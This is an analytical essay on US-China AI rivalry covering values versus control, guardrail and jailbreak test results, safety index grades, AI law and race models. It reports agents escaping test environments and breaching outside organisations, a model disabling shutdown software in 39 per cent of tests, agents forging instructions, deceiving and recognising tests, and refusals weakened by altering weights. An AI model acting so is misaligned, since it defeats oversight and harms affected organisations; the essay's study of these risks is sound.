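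All this is good evidence that Anthropic has an interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, but much weaker evidence that the danger is invented, because a company can profit from a true warning. In 2024, Chinese regulators described an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control, and they were not trying to contain China. Some of the people giving the warnings are also less involved in lobbying. Jacob Coxon, for example, had left Anthropic when he warned that developers seriously believe AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade.

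Anthropic also lost the Pentagon's business over its two limits on military use, which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Researchers at Fudan University argue that these limits have become part of its brand as a responsible company. That may be so, but the lost business suggests they are more than advertising. Amodei's proposal to slow down is harder to judge. It would also delay his own company's models, but American companies would find it easier to slow down if China could not buy the chips to catch up. Someone who sincerely feared AI and someone who mainly wanted to preserve an American lead could both have made that proposal.

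Beijing and President Trump each assume that an AI slowdown would favour the other's country. Beijing sees the calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back, according to The Korea Times. Guancha reports that Trump described a sick conspiracy against AI and data centres and said that only China was pleased about it.

Dong calls the risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry genuine. Rather than rely on American good faith, he proposes tests that third parties can repeat and tamper-evident records of what a model did. Cryptography could let outsiders check the records without seeing the model's parameters. He rejects the view, which Xiao attributes to many Chinese officials, that trust has to come before cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's weapons without trusting each other. Dong concedes that AI is harder to verify, partly because developers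 update models quickly and because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Chinese experts who call the risk common

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University takes a view like Dong's. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. In the center's report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun puts loss of control over advanced AI first among the technical problems that both countries face. He suggests that they think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of only competitors. Cai Cuihong of Fudan makes a similar argument in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), published in China Daily.

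These scholars write partly for foreigners, and Beijing benefits when foreigners see China as reasonable. Chinese developers' statements about their own products are therefore more telling. The Korea Times reports that a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". China has also had a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes since February 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk was becoming more concrete.

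Ordinary Chinese readers can find the American warnings too. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese pieces about four American essays on advanced AI, including one by Amodei. In 85 per cent of them, the writers summarised an essay without taking a side. Only 43 per cent mentioned the US-China rivalry, though all four essays discuss it at length. A financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that calls the Chinese Communist Party a threat.

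In May, before the summer's incidents, the researcher concluded that the Chinese state had no coherent story about such AI. The omissions complicate the good news. The editors probably censored themselves, and the hostile passages they removed would have made many readers suspicious of the warnings.

### Where the two portraits match

Several of the Chinese charges have a close American equivalent:

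| Charge | American version | Chinese version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival gives machines too much power in war | Work in 2015 and Esper in 2019, on Chinese weapons | Jiang Bin, on the US armed forces |
| The rival's AI spies on its users | The House Select Committee, on DeepSeek | The industry ministry, on Claude Code |
| The rival's AI threatens our infrastructure | Bessent, on attackers who use Chinese models | Chen Yixin, on Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
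| Calls to slow AI down help the rival | Trump | Beijing, according to The Korea Times |
| The rival has lost control of its AI | Rare among senior officials | State-led Weibo channels, on OpenAI |
| The rival steals our models | The White House, Bessent and the FBI | No close equivalent |

The charge that a rival has lost control of its AI is more common on the Chinese side. It is also the best documented Chinese charge, because it rests on incidents that OpenAI has confirmed. Most of the details came from American researchers and OpenAI's own report. American officials have no comparable reports about Chinese AI agents, so they would find it harder to make the same charge even if it were true.

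The two countries also describe their own AI differently. Bessent calls American laboratories a shield, which implies that they are strong and under control. Some Chinese accounts describe China's AI as practical. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports that a Chinese expert speaking in Tokyo said Chinese companies mostly want useful products such as robots, and that general AI does not drive the party's policy.

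On that account, China is safer because its aims are more modest, not because it has better control. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether China's models were advanced enough to encounter the dangers Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks".

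## Is the question whose values AI serves, or whether anyone can control it?

Americans and Chinese who argue about each other's AI are often arguing about who should direct it. Whether anyone will be able to direct it is a separate question, but researchers use the word "alignment" for both. They may call an AI aligned because it reliably does what its developer intends, or because those intentions are good. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) treats making an AI follow a set of values as a technical problem and choosing those values as a normative one. The American and Chinese governments would disagree about which values to choose even if every AI obeyed perfectly.

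Suppose two countries each build an AI agent to run a national news service. One government tells its agent to report whatever is true, including embarrassing news about ministers. The other tells its agent to protect the ruling party. If both agents obey, which country readers live in matters a great deal to them. But suppose both countries trained their agents on how many people finish each story, and both agents learned that invented scandals keep people reading. Readers in both countries then get invented scandals, including some about the ruling party that the second agent was told to protect.

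Real systems mostly fall somewhere in between. If c is the chance that an agent does as its government intends, and A and B are how good the results are when it serves the open government's aims or the party's, the difference that values make is roughly

c × (A − B)

As c rises from 0 to 1, the outcome goes from depending hardly at all on whose aims the agent serves to depending almost entirely on them. This assumes that both agents are equally likely to obey and that a disobedient agent does equal damage whoever built it. The second assumption is only roughly true, because a government that connects its agent to a surveillance network gives it more ways to do damage.

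Controlling an AI doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Misalignment or Misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an AI that faithfully pursues people's goals could still do catastrophic harm if those goals are bad. Whose orders an AI follows matters more as engineers get better at controlling it.

### The case for democratic AI

In July 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay in The Washington Post called *Who Will Control the Future of AI?* He saw only two possible answers. Either the United States and its allies would spread AI and its benefits widely, or authoritarian governments would use it to strengthen and expand their power. If authoritarian governments took the lead, he expected them to develop new tools for spying and cyberattacks and to make companies hand over users' data.

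Amodei set out a fuller plan that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He therefore proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to the same equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting this offer than competing.

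The plan depends on AI making a country much stronger. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei compares very powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in every field. They would speed up science and the economy, and could also control swarms of drones and analyse intelligence.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a democracy's own citizens, but he wanted intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from within.

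Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case most starkly in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He also thought a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police who might refuse an order, so the coups and uprisings that usually end dictatorships would fail.

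Together, these essays make the serious argument that if somebody is going to build such AI anyway, a country that holds back only lets another go first. In a democracy, voters can remove a bad government and courts can restrain it, but a dictatorship backed by superintelligence might never end. The argument rests on whether a country can correct its rulers' mistakes, not on whether Americans are better people than the Chinese.

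Aschenbrenner also argued that being ahead would help a country control AI. Rendall and colleagues quote his view that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leading country could give up part of its lead to do extra work on alignment. On this view, a country that wants safe AI has to get ahead first.

### Amodei's limit on slowing down

By September 2026 Amodei was much more worried about control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. He warned other companies not to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

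Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But he said American companies should slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, especially over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. His reason, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), was that those projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He added that even if the projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

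Amodei can reasonably fear both the military danger, which arises only if Chinese developers keep control of their AI, and the alignment danger, which arises only if they don't. But he also assumes that American companies are careful and Chinese ones are not. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. Shultz also disputes that American companies are "carefully preventing" these failures, since OpenAI had disclosed six more examples of worrying behaviour that same week. Amodei's own warning that incidents had happened across the American industry supports Shultz's second objection.

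In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and gave this as one reason against stopping. He also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He praised the incident channel with China and wanted to keep the export controls.

### Socialist values and sovereignty

China made values part of its law on AI before any of these essays appeared. Its interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party's list of these values includes patriotism and harmony, as well as democracy and freedom as the party understands them. The rules also forbid content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system or splitting the country. A company can obey these rules only if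 it can control what its model produces, so Chinese regulators have a political reason as well as a safety reason to care about control.

Abroad, Chinese officials talk more about sovereignty than socialism. In October 2023 Beijing published a Global AI Governance Initiative that called on AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve. It opposed ideological blocs that keep others from developing AI, and the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also said AI should remain under human control, so it covered both problems that people call alignment.

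Altman and Amodei want AI to favour one kind of government everywhere, while Beijing officially wants each government to decide for itself. Emmie Hine, a researcher on AI ethics, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* that China's language of ethical pluralism probably combines conviction with diplomatic strategy. She contrasts it with American talk of "American values", which she considers ill-defined and used as a weapon against China. But she points out that China's account of AI for the people leaves out domestic critics and the Uighurs of Xinjiang, whom the state uses AI to watch and detain. Beijing's pluralism offers little to citizens who disagree with their own government.

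Beijing talks about AI in terms of sovereignty, which explains why the American plans look so hostile there. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

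Some Chinese developers distrust American companies rather than the American government. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu imagines a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves and everyone else gets weak versions. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and thinks it should be open and cheap for everyone. His fear closely resembles Amodei's fear of the Chinese Communist Party, because both men expect a small group abroad to succeed in controlling AI and then misuse it.

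### An AI that serves neither side

Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI, argued against the idea of an AI race in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023). In an ordinary arms race, a country that gets far enough ahead wins. With AI, she argued, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case everyone loses by hurrying. She compared this to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far bank. They could all get across by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that he should sprint, even though it might break the ice, because someone else might sprint less carefully.

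Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as highly competent people. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build it isn't in a powerful country's own interest, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. They also doubt that the winner would gain complete control over the losers.

Rendall and colleagues add that a state that won the race to superintelligence might end up ruling the others. If the AI escaped control, it could rule instead, and the state that built it would be no better off than its rival. The AI would not need to be hostile. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a dam.

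They also answer Aschenbrenner on his own terms. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help an American dictator as well as prevent a Chinese one. China might attack before the United States finished building it. Washington also might not use its lead to work on safety, since in their view the Trump administration had shown little concern about alignment. The October guidance on control incidents and the channel with Beijing slightly weaken the last objection, though neither requires anyone to slow down.

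### Where they disagree

Amodei and his critics agree that AI could escape control and that a Chinese dictatorship with superintelligence would be bad. They differ partly on how likely control is. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems, but doubts they will be enough for much more capable ones, about which nobody has direct evidence. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. This suggests that researchers don't share a confidence that AI will stay under control,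 although an AI could seek power and fail to get it.

People also disagree about how bad a rival's obedient AI would be. Anyone who expects it to bring a permanent world dictatorship may reasonably accept a large risk of losing control of AI to prevent that. Rendall and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which cites the Cold War phrase "better dead than Red" and warns that, by the same reasoning, officials might tolerate a risk of 10 per cent or more.

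The risk is harder to justify if a Chinese lead would be smaller or shorter. Bauschard asks what China would be leading in. Turning a better model into a drone fleet takes minerals, factories and trained engineers, and a rival's next release may wipe out the model's advantage. He still wants the United States to match China, but he thinks Amodei has skipped steps in the argument. Aschenbrenner would probably reply that superintelligence could supply many of the missing steps itself. But as Bauschard says, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else, it is unclear why the United States should expect to control it.

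Finally, they disagree about whether haste makes control less likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that developers can build AGI faster if they ignore safety, and that a race takes time and money away from alignment research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the two countries to work on safety together. Aschenbrenner can accept all of this and still want a lead, because a country that is only level with its rival can't slow down without falling behind.

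A lead helps with control only if the leader eventually uses it to slow down. Amodei proposes to do that, which makes his position stronger than Aschenbrenner's. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. But China's progress limits how long he would slow down, and that may be less time than the problem takes to solve. If American companies are one year ahead and control takes five years to solve, his plan fails unless China agrees to slow down too. Export controls might lengthen the lead, but they also make China less willing to agree.

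### When values crowd out control

People can overlook whether anyone can control AI without denying that control is a problem. In his title, Altman asks *who* will control the future of AI, which assumes that somebody will.

*Promethean Rivalry*, by CNAS, lists loss of control among the dangers of AI agents and compares it to NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack that spread out of control and hit Russia as well. But it considers China's poor safety culture probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk. It therefore suggests that spreading American AI faster than China spreads its own may do more good than limited agreements on safety, and that Washington should talk less about risks when it promotes American AI abroad. This reasoning assumes that American companies can control the AI they sell. If they can't, countries that buy it instead of Chinese AI are no better protected against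 losing control.

Governments can also mistake a test of an AI's values for a test of whether it can be controlled. Checking a chatbot's answers for censorship, or for compliance with censorship rules, doesn't show whether an agent built on the same model would stop when told to.

Talking about values can also make cooperation harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, freelance policy adviser Falcucci cites a study which found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He suggests starting with what each side stands to lose, even if Amodei is right about China.

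Still, values are the right subject when people control an AI well enough to get what they want from it. The possibility that a superintelligence might one day escape everyone's control is no answer to a complaint about the surveillance of Uighurs. Values also matter within a country. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman named two major risks: that humans lose control of AI, and that one person or company gains too much power through it. Solving the control problem would do nothing to prevent that concentration of power, and might make it easier.

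One way to check an argument about values is to suppose that the AI won't obey. The complaint about surveillance still holds, because the police already use those systems successfully. The argument that America should build superintelligence first because American values are better fails, since an AI that ignored its developers would ignore their values too.

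## Is one side in fact more careless than the other?

CNAS and Amodei both rely on the claim that Chinese developers take fewer precautions than American ones. Much of that claim is testable, and by late 2026 researchers in both countries had tested parts of it.

A developer is careless if it skips a precaution that it ought to have taken. American courts sometimes judge this with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

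B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of an accident without it, and L is the damage the accident would do. More capable models can do more damage, so their developers owe more care. A company can therefore take more precautions than its rival and still be the more careless of the two.

No single test can show which side is more careless. A company might train its models to refuse harmful requests but give its agents unrestricted internet access during testing, or isolate its agents but publish nothing about what they tried to do. Legal duties matter too, because a company can drop a voluntary precaution whenever it becomes inconvenient.

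### Refusing harmful requests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has run the best-known comparisons. In September 2025 it published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some tests used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. With it, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tried to hijack AI agents with malicious instructions. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as the leading American agents. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

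CAISI is not a neutral tester. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, responded to its results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, noting that its chart shows China falling further behind while an independent index shows a fairly steady gap. But that objection concerns the models' capabilities, and testers outside the government have also found that DeepSeek's guardrails are weak. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for the research group FAR.AI and got past its safeguards in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts, on subjects from biological weapons to terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged. Their tests did not establish how far DeepSeek's guardrails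 trail American ones.

Some of the evidence comes from China. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank, which had no obvious reason to favour the Americans, evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Newer Chinese models have done better in some respects. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers made 30 malicious cyber requests, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it either, though a system that kept inventing new attacks succeeded against it sooner than against the closed American models. But it never refused when testers asked it to build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without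 saying they meant harm. GLM-5.2 seems to be better at recognising malicious wording than dangerous tasks.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries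 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

CAISI's method favours the American models in one way. American companies add filters that check what users ask and what the model produces. CAISI left these filters on when it tested American guardrails, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without any. This is a sensible way to find out what a criminal could get from the model, since a criminal can do the same, but a poor way to judge how carefully Z.ai runs its own service. CAISI warns that tests of that service might give different results. A fairer test of carelessness would compare the companies' own services with each other, and compare open-weight models separately.

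Open weights would undermine even good guardrails. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its parameters, and that the model could still do most of its normal work. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source programmers need strong defensive tools too, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control them. Wider access to those tools is a real benefit, so publishing the weights may be a defensible risk despite the harm, though it can't be undone.

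Chinese companies are behind on guardrails. The evidence for this is strong because it comes from a US agency, a British institute, an American competitor, independent researchers and a Chinese think tank.

### Testing and safety plans

The broadest comparison of companies' precautions is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey. The table leaves out two of those areas and the French company Mistral, which came last.

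| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US) | C | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | F | D | F |
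| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | D- | F | F |

Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders. Existential safety covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and nobody did well at it.

On the index's scale, where A+ is 4.3 and F is 0, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But not all the American companies can be called careful. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the two averages, and Z.ai and Alibaba got better grades than both Meta and xAI on current harms, which includes performance on safety benchmarks.

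The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and companies earn part of their index score by engaging with the institute. The indicators include whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. The institute did try to be fair to Chinese companies. It gave the experts a guide to Chinese regulation, and one of the experts, Zeng Yi, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

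A bigger problem is that the experts mostly graded what companies had published. The institute admits that it is hard to tell whether a company is doing little about safety or just disclosing little. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before most of the summer's incidents became public. The good marks for American safety frameworks are therefore for written plans, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already begun to weaken theirs by diluting or dropping promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

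Chinese companies publish very little about the safety of their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that it found model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and that only nine of those had results by launch. SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way, so there is no American figure to compare with the 3.6 per cent. The 857 probably include many minor versions, for which few companies anywhere would publish a separate report. It is more telling that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

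A company can test a model and keep the results to itself. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests. Baptista and Chen report that the company also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, which one observer took as a sign that Chinese practice was maturing. The model's safeguards still could not withstand a simple attack, but a wholly careless company would not have delayed the release.

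China is also getting more outside testers. CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, has invited companies to register for a first round of safety assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In July, AI Safety in China announced a new version of Concordia AI's platform for monitoring the risks of advanced models. In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of a new DeepSeek model. The group said DeepSeek had given it no money or special access.

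Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model behaved better than earlier versions in several tests, including one on blackmail. When Fangcun warned it of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When Fangcun also told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. Its behaviour outside tests may be better or worse, since it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

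The three leading American companies have fuller plans than their Chinese rivals and, as far as outsiders can tell, test more thoroughly. But the Chinese companies may do more than they publish.

### Agents that got out

American companies have the worse public record on containment, since about half of the roughly 30 cases they disclosed reached outside organisations such as Hugging Face and the Australian health system. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations.

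The AI Security Institute's 122 test runs should be counted separately from developers' lapses. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in all, but the institute had given them internet access, so the lapse in containment was its own. Eurasia Review reports that by October the institute had described extra network isolation and real-time monitoring. If a government body that specialises in dangerous models can make this mistake, a commercial laboratory in a hurry can easily make it too, in any country.

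Reuters looked for similar events in China by examining more than 200 documents and interviewing a dozen experts and industry insiders, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Reuters found at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. It found no evidence that any had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

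Chinese laboratories have also reported smaller failures. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, written by Colville for the Australian think tank ASPI, cites examples from their technical papers. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early training because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". Agents at Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek used whatever network access they had to look for test answers online. DeepSeek's agents found another route to GitHub after being refused access, tried to forge official instructions, and brought down internal systems.

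The closest Chinese equivalent to the American cases may be ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba. Its developers noticed that it had connected to an outside machine and was using their computers to mine cryptocurrency, according to The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*. Security systems detected and stopped the activity, and there was no sign that the agent had spread.

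Colville found no public evidence that a Chinese model had broken out of a properly secured test environment. Ding and Anderson later described Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment, which may be an exception. But a British institute was running the model, so the escape is better evidence of what Kimi K3 can do than of how carefully Moonshot contains it.

Weak guardrails and failed containment are different faults. The first can lead to misuse and the second to loss of control. Developers can reduce misuse by training models better or keeping the weights private. To contain an agent, they need an isolated network and staff who notice when the agent leaves it. In Anthropic's guardrail tests, Claude resisted every simple attack, yet Anthropic's models still got into other people's systems.

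### Why is the Chinese record shorter?

Chinese laboratories may be better at containing their agents, but the agents themselves don't seem to be better behaved than American ones. In one experiment, agents competed for a fictional contract, and those running on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot models made false claims in 84 to 88 per cent of sessions. American models behaved similarly.

Secrecy is an obvious alternative explanation. Since 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville points out that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI published its own account. He thinks neither the developer nor the victim would be as likely to go public in China. Information about emergencies of all kinds has also become scarcer under Xi Jinping.

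Even so, Beijing can't silence a victim in Germany or Australia. The lack of known victims abroad is therefore better evidence that Chinese AI has been contained than the lack of known victims in China. It isn't conclusive, because victims may not recognise an AI agent or know where it came from, as happened with the German wiki.

Capability probably explains a good deal. A weak test environment looks strong when the agent inside can't find a way out. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It also never took full control of the target in 41 exploit-building tasks; the best American models did so in about 20. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that Chinese agents show the same warning signs that American laboratories are seeing, "in less capable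 systems".

Estimates of the capability gap vary. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. By August, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Chinese officials in the spring. On one benchmark, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If few serious cases have been recorded at Chinese laboratories mainly because their models are less capable, more should start to appear in late 2026 or early 2027. If none do, better containment and better secrecy will both become more likely explanations.

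Luck matters too. Suppose that Chinese agents were exactly as likely to get out as American ones, but that Chinese laboratories ran a tenth as many of them. About 15 American cases reached outsiders, so one would expect 1.5 Chinese cases. If the cases were independent of each other, the chance of seeing none would be

e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

or about one in five. If Chinese laboratories ran as many agents as American ones, the chance would be practically zero, and luck would explain nothing. Outsiders don't know how many agents either country's laboratories run.

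American companies have a better record on disclosure than Chinese ones, though they have often been slow. They published embarrassing cases even though no comprehensive federal law required it. Among Chinese companies, Colville finds DeepSeek the most forthcoming and MiniMax the most opaque. Moonshot wrote about its difficulties in controlling Kimi K3 but didn't mention that the model tended to leave the test environment to look for answers. Sometimes the company may not be the one deciding what to disclose. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

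### What the law requires

On paper, China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Sheehan calls China's rules the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models. But regulators first designed these rules to control what AI tells people. According to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules still mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess what their most capable models could do. The AI Safety Governance Framework discusses deception and escape at length, but it is nonbinding guidance.

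Loss of control has not been Beijing's most urgent concern. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. This may be changing. A Chinese report on agents proposes eight new standards, including some for security testing, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. On 30 September, Zeng Yi argued in a Central Party School newspaper, which party officials read, that nobody should deploy superintelligence until scientists have confirmed that people can control it.

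In the United States, the most relevant binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Under the voluntary federal guidance on control incidents, companies should preserve evidence, notify the people affected and check containment before they restart.

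| Duty | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register and test models | Yes, with an early focus on controlling information | No general federal duty |
| Publish a plan for catastrophic risks | No | Yes, for the largest developers in California |
| Report serious incidents to government | Yes, for cybersecurity incidents | Yes in California |
| Tell the public about incidents | No | No comprehensive federal duty |

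Chinese law gives the government more power over a model before people use it, while California law deals more directly with the dangers that Amodei and the Chinese framework both describe. Neither country's law guarantees that a company in one country will find out if an AI agent from the other has escaped.

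## How does the belief turn a shared risk into a reason to go faster?

A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to slow down. But if it thinks the rival's AI is the dangerous one, the same fear can become a reason to hurry, because going slowly makes the rival more likely to finish first. Whether this reasoning is sound depends on the odds, which are easiest to examine first in a model where nobody is biased.

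### A race between unbiased teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

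Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, can expect two effects:

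- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ.
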